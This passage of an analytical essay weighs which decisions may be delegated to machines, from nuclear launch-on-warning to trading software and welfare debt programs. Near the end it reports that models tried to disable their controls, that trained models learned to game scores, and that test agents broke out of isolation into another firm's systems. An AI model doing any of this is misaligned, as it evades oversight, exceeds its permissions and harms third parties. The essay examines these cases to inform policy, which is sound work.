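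A system that acted on warning would also have to be far more reliable than any warning system so far. Even if it had two good sensors and only one false alarm in ten fooled both, it would start a war by mistake about once every 27 years. Engineers could not test it against a real attack, and a trained model would have to learn from simulations, much as Wiener feared in 1960. An enemy or a third party could try to trigger it with false signals. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre and strongly favoured military AI, said in 2019 that nuclear command and control was the one area where he would pause.

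### Promises to keep the decision human

Several governments have since promised that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Britain said in its 2022 defence AI strategy that its nuclear weapons would remain under human political control, whatever use it made of AI. The American Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 promised to keep a human in the loop. The United States, Britain and France also made a joint commitment to human control in a paper for the 2022 review of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, the first such statement by the United States and China together. Russia did not join either of these joint statements.

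None of these promises is a treaty, and no outsider can check whether a country is keeping them. American law does not go much further. A bill introduced in 2023 would have barred spending on any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but it did not pass. The defence act for 2025 contains a statement of policy that AI should not weaken the requirement that people act before a president's nuclear order is carried out. A later Congress or president could change that policy.

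The UN General Assembly adopted a resolution in late 2025 on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control. More than 100 states supported it, but it is not binding, and the United States and Russia voted against it. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons are unlikely to produce binding rules for nuclear systems, because they take place under a convention on conventional weapons.

The promises also differ in scope. Biden and Xi spoke only of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The American, British and French wording also covers actions "critical to informing" that decision, which could include early warning and advice. It requires human involvement in those actions but does not rule out AI, and the three governments have not said how much involvement is enough. Anthony Cotton, the general in charge of American nuclear forces, said in 2024 that AI would improve decision-making but must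 never make the decision. A president with five minutes to decide could follow that rule and still act on an AI system's assessment that an attack is under way.

Podvig argues that having a human in the loop guarantees very little. In 1980, officers gave too much weight to a screen of random numbers even though the sensor data beside it showed no attack. He asks what they would have done if the screen had shown an assessment from a sophisticated AI system. Calling NORAD might not have helped, because NORAD's staff might not have known how the system had reached its conclusion.

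The false attack of June 1980 was also easy to reject because it was absurd. A trained model's mistake could look as convincing as the simulated attack of November 1979, which officers recognized as false by checking the satellite and radar data directly. If the same model had already interpreted that data for them, they would have lost their best way to check the warning.

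## General rules for what may be delegated

Several governments have promised that people will keep the decision to use nuclear weapons. No comparable agreement sets out which other decisions a machine may make. Philosophers, sociologists and engineers have proposed rules based on the kind of decision, the kind of system, the worst action the system could take, its track record, or who is responsible for the result. Each rule addresses some of the failures described so far but not others.

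### Judgement and calculation

In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist. It troubled him that people confided in it. In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that computers should never make important decisions, however capable they become. According to Just Tech's short summary of the book, also titled *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he distinguished deciding, a computation that can in principle be programmed, from choosing, which requires judgement and draws on emotion and other non-mathematical factors. Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) quotes his conclusion that some acts of thought "ought to be attempted only by humans".

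Weizenbaum's examples were the decisions of judges and psychiatrists. He granted that a computer might sometimes reach the correct decision, but he objected to delegating these decisions however accurate the computer was, because he thought it would always decide on grounds that no person should accept.

In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, the philosopher James Moor (1979) replied that Weizenbaum had confused a lack of information with a lack of competence. A doctor from outside a community may still treat its illnesses better than anyone living there. Similarly, a computer may be good at choosing antibiotics even though it never catches an infection. Moor accepted that nobody can score a judge's rulings as simply right or wrong, but he argued that people can assess a judge's reasons and could assess a computer's in the same way.

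Moor's own limit is much narrower. He thought computers should never decide our basic goals and values, such as promoting human life and reducing suffering, or how to rank them. People judge every other decision by these goals and values, so they would have no standard for judging a machine's changes to them. He admitted that this rules out very little, because people seldom change their basic goals either.

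Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, doubts that anyone can enforce even this limit, because values are bound up with the decisions computers already make. Cruise's car illustrates her point. The rule that made it pull over after a collision gave clearing the road priority over the possibility that someone was trapped underneath. Moor could answer that engineers chose that priority and the car only applied it. That answer is less convincing for a trained model, which may have picked up its priorities from data without anyone choosing them.

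The philosopher Scott Robbins bases his rule on the machine's output instead. He argues that a machine may report that a photograph shows a gun, because a person can check this, but should not label someone "suspicious" or an applicant "good", because these are evaluations with no fact to check them against. His rule is easier to apply than Weizenbaum's, since an engineer can read through the list of possible outputs.

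All three limits would have allowed Robodebt. Dividing a year's wages by 26 is pure calculation, the size of a debt is a matter of fact, and the program did not change society's basic goals. Treating averaged wages as proof of a debt was a judgement, as Weizenbaum could object, but officials made it when they designed the scheme and left only the arithmetic to the program.

Weizenbaum's rule works better for the Patriot shootdowns, because a decision to kill is clearly a choice and so must stay with a person. That made sense in Iraq in 2003, but it would leave a battery almost defenceless against a mass of incoming missiles. The rule applies equally to both situations, because the kind of decision is the same. Robbins's rule would not have helped, because "missile" is a factual label, even when it is wrong.

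### Complex and tightly coupled systems

Perrow, whose theory of normal accidents appeared in 1984, judged whole technologies by comparing each one's potential for catastrophe with what society would lose without it. He argued that society should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons, restrict technologies like genetic engineering, and tolerate and improve the rest, including chemical plants and aviation. He did not think better management could make nuclear power and weapons safe enough. A complex system needs staff who are free to improvise when something odd happens, while a tightly coupled one needs them to follow orders instantly, and he thought no organisation could do both.

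Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, looked for organisations that seemed to run dangerous technology safely. One example was the American aircraft carrier, where jets land in quick succession on a crowded deck, near fuel and bombs, and much of the young crew is new each year. Yet serious accidents are rare. The researchers credited leaders who put safety first, constant training, several people checking the same thing, and authority that passes to whoever sees the problem, so that even a junior sailor can stop a landing. If these "high-reliability" theorists are right, the safety of a dangerous technology depends largely on who runs it.

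Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear forces. He expected the optimists to do well, since these forces were well funded and disciplined and had never caused an accidental war. But the archives contained a series of near misses. On the night of 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned this alarm into the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them. Three days later, radar operators reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida, because someone had been running a test tape just as a satellite came over the horizon. NORAD made a similar mistake with test data in 1979.

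Sagan concluded that the record fitted Perrow's theory better. Safety devices had created new ways to fail, as the alarm in Wisconsin did, and organisations had often hidden their mistakes instead of learning from them. A high-reliability theorist could reply that somebody caught the error every time. That is less reassuring the more it depended on luck, and a record of near misses cannot show how much it did.

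Perrow's rule is clear on nuclear weapons, but no nuclear power has followed it, and it does not cover how much to automate while the weapons exist. The rule also gives the wrong result for Robodebt. That scheme was easy to understand and moved slowly enough for years of appeals, so by Perrow's criteria Australia could have tolerated it.

The high-reliability reply has a different weakness, because good organisation protects people from a fast machine mainly through the work they do before switching it on. A sailor on a carrier has a few seconds to wave off a landing, but the unwanted positions in Knight's account probably passed their limit in less than a second. A more careful firm would have checked all eight servers and read the 97 e-mails. Once the market opened, even the most alert staff could not have prevented all the losses.

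### The worst action and whether anyone can undo it

Recent proposals set limits on individual actions. *Intelligent AI Delegation* recommends stricter limits for irreversible actions, such as making a trade or deleting a database, than for easily reversed ones, such as drafting an e-mail. Another of its criteria is how easily someone can verify the result, because the owner needs to trust the machine less when checking takes almost no effort.

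*Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) describes "bounded delegation", in which the owner specifies which actions a system may take, under what conditions, on what evidence, and with what review or means of reversal. People must set these bounds in advance, and the system may not write its own. The bounds should narrow when there is less evidence. For example, a program that defends a network might briefly disconnect a suspicious computer on its own, but need an operator's confirmation before permanently changing a security policy.

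Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, use the term "delegation envelope" for the set of actions a program may take alone. Their example is a program that rebooks an employee's trip after a meeting moves:

| Action | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Hold a seat on a domestic flight, in the same cabin, for up to 200 more than the old fare | Acts alone |
| Hold a seat when the increase is close to the limit of 200 | Asks |
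| Buy a ticket, or change an international trip | Refuses until a person approves |

The program may hold a seat because it can release it later. It must also use the current travel policy and airline data less than 15 minutes old, because its permission to act does not cover acting on stale information.

Often the program cannot be certain that an action is inside the envelope. Armesto and Kolb would then let it act alone only if the probability is above a threshold, which rises with the severity of the action. They leave the threshold open. One way to set it is to compare the cost of asking, *W*, with the loss from a wrong action, *L*. If the program is right with probability *p*, acting alone loses (1 − *p*) × *L* on average, so it should act without asking only if

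*p* > 1 − *W* / *L*

Suppose asking a person takes $5 of their time. If wrongly holding a seat costs $20, the program should act without asking only when it is at least 75 per cent likely to be right. If a mistake could waste $1,000 on a non-refundable ticket, the threshold rises to 99.5 per cent. As the possible loss grows, the threshold approaches certainty and the program almost always asks. The calculation depends on an accurate estimate of the program's reliability. Cruise's car, which misread its collision, might still have rated its reading above the threshold.

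The rule would have failed at Knight if it had been applied to one action at a time. The router's 4 million executions averaged about 100 shares each, and nobody would have asked a person to approve such a small trade. Armesto and Kolb foresee this problem, noting that an institution may forbid a sequence of steps even though it allows each step alone, as when one employee drafts a payment and then approves it. They therefore add limits on the whole sequence, including its total risk. The rule would have worked well at Knight with such a limit connected to the router.

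Armesto and Kolb's scheme works badly for Robodebt. A demand for a few thousand dollars is modest and looks reversible, since the government eventually repaid the money, but the refunds could not undo the deaths. The letters were also within the policy of the department that sent them, and Armesto and Kolb concede that a harmful policy can still authorise harmful action. Their scheme does require the owner to state what evidence is admissible. An honest answer would have ruled out using an annual total to establish what someone earned in a fortnight, but the officials who wanted the savings would have written that answer. The proposal is also untested, since the paper reports no experiments.

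### Demonstrated performance

Moor would decide what to delegate to a computer by looking at evidence of its competence. Whenever a computer makes decisions, he wrote, people should ask exactly what it is competent to do and how that has been shown. He imagined a company announcing that a computer had decided to lay off 20 per cent of the staff, when it had only listed the employees with the least seniority. Asking what the computer was competent to do would have revealed that it hadn't made the decision.

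The way to show that a machine is competent depends on the task. If every decision turns out clearly right or wrong, as with bets on horses, a long record is enough and the machine's reasons hardly matter. If experts disagree about the right answer, its reasons matter more. Moor's example was MYCIN, an early program with more than 200 rules that recommended drugs for bacterial infections and could explain its advice. In a preliminary evaluation, experts accepted 75 per cent of its recommendations.

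Moor rejected the maxim that people should always be able to override a computer. If computers drove cars more safely than people, he argued, and accidents soared whenever someone took over, there would be a strong case for preventing passengers from taking over. This was hypothetical in 1979, but Waymo's record now supports the premise that software can drive more safely than people, at least on the city streets where its cars operate. The record does not show what would happen if passengers could intervene.

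Waymo's record justifies delegating only the kind of driving that Waymo measured, and the calculation of test miles showed that no single software release drives far enough to prove its safety by its death rate. An owner who relies on performance to justify delegation therefore has to keep measuring it and be ready to withdraw permission for a single task, as California did with freeway driving.

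The rule would have prevented Robodebt, because the department's comparison in 2014 had shown how badly averaging performed. But nobody could collect the required evidence for automatic nuclear launch. To be 95 per cent confident that a system would fire by mistake less than once in 1,000 years, its owners would have to run it for about 3,000 years without a mistaken launch order. Simulations are quicker, but they include only the causes of error that somebody thought of. In October 1960 an American radar in Greenland reported a missile attack after its signals bounced off the rising moon.

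*There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*, an essay on computers and nuclear weapons, concludes that nobody can ever build a computer reliable enough to decide whether to launch after a warning. That is hard to prove, but the case against delegating this decision can rest on the weaker claim that nobody can demonstrate such reliability beforehand. For that claim to be enough, the rule must put the burden of proof on whoever wants to delegate, because critics who had to prove the system unsafe would be just as short of evidence.

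### Someone to answer for the result

Moor also observed that one cannot sue a computer, and several philosophers have used this to argue for a limit on delegation. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that we can fairly blame people only for what they could foresee and control. When an ordinary machine does harm, we blame the operator for misusing it or the manufacturer for building it badly. But if a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, neither may be able to predict what it will do, and then there is nobody we can fairly hold responsible if it hurts someone.

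Robert Sparrow applied the argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Suppose an autonomous weapon kills soldiers who are surrendering. The programmers may have warned that it could choose unexpected targets, and the commander did not choose this one. Punishing the machine is pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that a just war requires somebody to answer for each death, and concluded that armies should not use such weapons. *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, argues more generally that a computer's decisions need not be worse than ours but differ in kind, because a computer cannot grasp what killing or torture means to the victim.

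The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish thinks people do find someone to blame, but often the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the reputation of the technology and its makers, as the front of a car crumples to protect the driver. After the F/A-18 shootdown, an army board recommended a reprimand for the officer whose order had set off an automatic launch. After Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company, although Uber had turned off the car's original automatic braking.

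Lawyers reply that the law can assign responsibility without finding anyone at fault. An employer pays for many of the wrongs its employees commit at work, and a manufacturer pays for injuries from a defective product even if it was careful. The EU's revised product liability law, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, includes software. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals directly with Elish's complaint. Under the Act, a company will be legally responsible for how its self-driving system drives, and the person in the driver's seat will be immune from prosecution for most driving offences while the system is in control.

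Such laws can get victims compensated and give companies a reason to be careful. They do not fully meet Sparrow's objection, because he wanted somebody to be morally answerable for a death, which an insurance payment does not achieve. But he would have to explain why the commander who chose to send an unpredictable weapon is not answerable for that choice.

Knight's router would have passed a test of accountability. It followed fixed rules, so Matthias's responsibility gap did not arise. It had one owner, which bore the loss, and the chief executive had signed a certificate about its controls. This accountability settled who paid, but it did not prevent the loss. In Robodebt, too, people wrote the rule and other people approved it. The courts eventually made the government pay, but it paid with taxpayers' money, years after the harm.

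A duty to give reasons takes effect earlier. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) draws on American administrative law, which deals with a similar problem when Congress delegates power to agencies that know more than it does. Congress must give an agency a principle to follow and speak explicitly on questions of major importance. The agency must state its true reasons, not ones it made up afterwards, and judges can check them without being experts in the field. The paper is about using AI to govern AI, so it applies to benefits or trading only by analogy, but the analogy fits Robodebt well. If each letter had said "we have assumed that you earned the same amount every fortnight", casual workers could have seen the mistake.

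Software needs such a rule more than staff do. As Dykstra points out, an employee who approves something can be questioned and punished, and people usually say when they are unsure. When a program approves something, nobody is responsible unless its owner has assigned responsibility beforehand.

### The case against full autonomy

Two papers from 2025 propose a single upper limit for all AI, though they define it differently. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, describe five levels of control. At the lowest, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the next three levels, the model chooses between paths, picks tools, and decides whether to continue, respectively. The paper would rule out the highest level, at which the model writes and runs new code beyond any constraints set in advance.

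Mitchell and colleagues reviewed products, industry surveys and research. They list 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and judge how greater autonomy affects each. Autonomy can make a system more helpful and efficient, but they expect risks to safety, security and privacy to grow with every level. Up to the fourth level, developers control what code the system can use, so they can block a dangerous action, such as contact with an outside party. At the fifth, the system can create security holes that nobody foresaw. Mitchell and colleagues find no clear benefit in that last step. Their argument is careful, but they did not measure how much harm systems at each level have done.

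They also cite the false alarm of June 1980. It is a good example of the value of human checks but weak evidence about full autonomy, because the computers involved had no authority to launch anything.

*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) defines a fully autonomous system as one that develops its own objectives without responsible human oversight. It gives 12 arguments against such systems, which range from human extinction to job losses. The most striking evidence comes from experiments in which leading models, strongly nudged to pursue a goal, tried to disable the controls on them. The count of AI incidents in the news is less convincing. It stayed below 100 for seven years and rose to more than 600 after ChatGPT launched, but wider use and closer press attention would raise it even if each system were no more dangerous than before.

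Adewumi and colleagues also answer the objection that human involvement slows progress, replying that removing it would leave people with nothing meaningful to contribute. To those who hope to make AI friendly to humanity from the start, they reply that developers already try, and that training on human feedback has brought its own faults, such as models that learn to score well without doing what their makers wanted. Some people doubt that an AI could rationally change its final goal, but experiments have recorded models departing from the goals people gave them. Mitchell and colleagues mention another argument for full autonomy, that it could offset human error and irrationality. The Cruise and Patriot cases show that machines add errors of their own, although Waymo's record shows that accepting these in place of human errors can still be worthwhile.

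More seriously, neither ban would have covered the failures in this history, because Knight's router, the Robodebt program and the Patriot computer did not write code or choose objectives. The definitions also conflict. Mitchell and colleagues would call an agent fully autonomous if it writes and runs unrestricted code to reach a goal its user has set, but Adewumi and colleagues would not. The latter group proposes "responsible human oversight" as a remedy but leaves developers to define it in each field. Human review reduces errors only when the machine is wrong often enough that reviewers correct more mistakes than they introduce. A ban on full autonomy may be sensible for the most capable agents, but it does not help the owner of an ordinary program decide what to delegate.

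### Is narrowness itself a limit?

A narrow system can do only a few kinds of thing. Knight's router could send orders to a stock exchange, but it could not move money out of the firm's bank account or persuade an employee to raise its limit. This makes several of the rules easier to follow, because an owner can list everything a narrow program can do, decide on each item, and test the program on a single task.

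A narrow system can still act very often or take actions on which a great deal depends. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) mostly discusses far more capable systems, but it notes that limited ones can also be hard to control if people deploy them widely or connect them to important decisions. The Slammer worm did little except copy itself, yet it reached most of the vulnerable machines in the world within ten minutes. A program that could only launch missiles would be very narrow, but each launch could kill many people.

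Narrow systems usually stay within the powers that people have built into them. Even the worms spread by methods that their makers had written. General-purpose agents, however, can find routes that nobody planned. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that agents it was testing had broken into another company's systems in July. Those systems were not part of the test. The testers had meant to keep the agents isolated while they worked on a task, but the agents were skilled enough to find a way out. The owner of a payment program can work out the largest possible loss from the permissions on its account. That isn't enough for a general-purpose agent, because it could obtain further permissions, and its owner may not know which ones until it has them.
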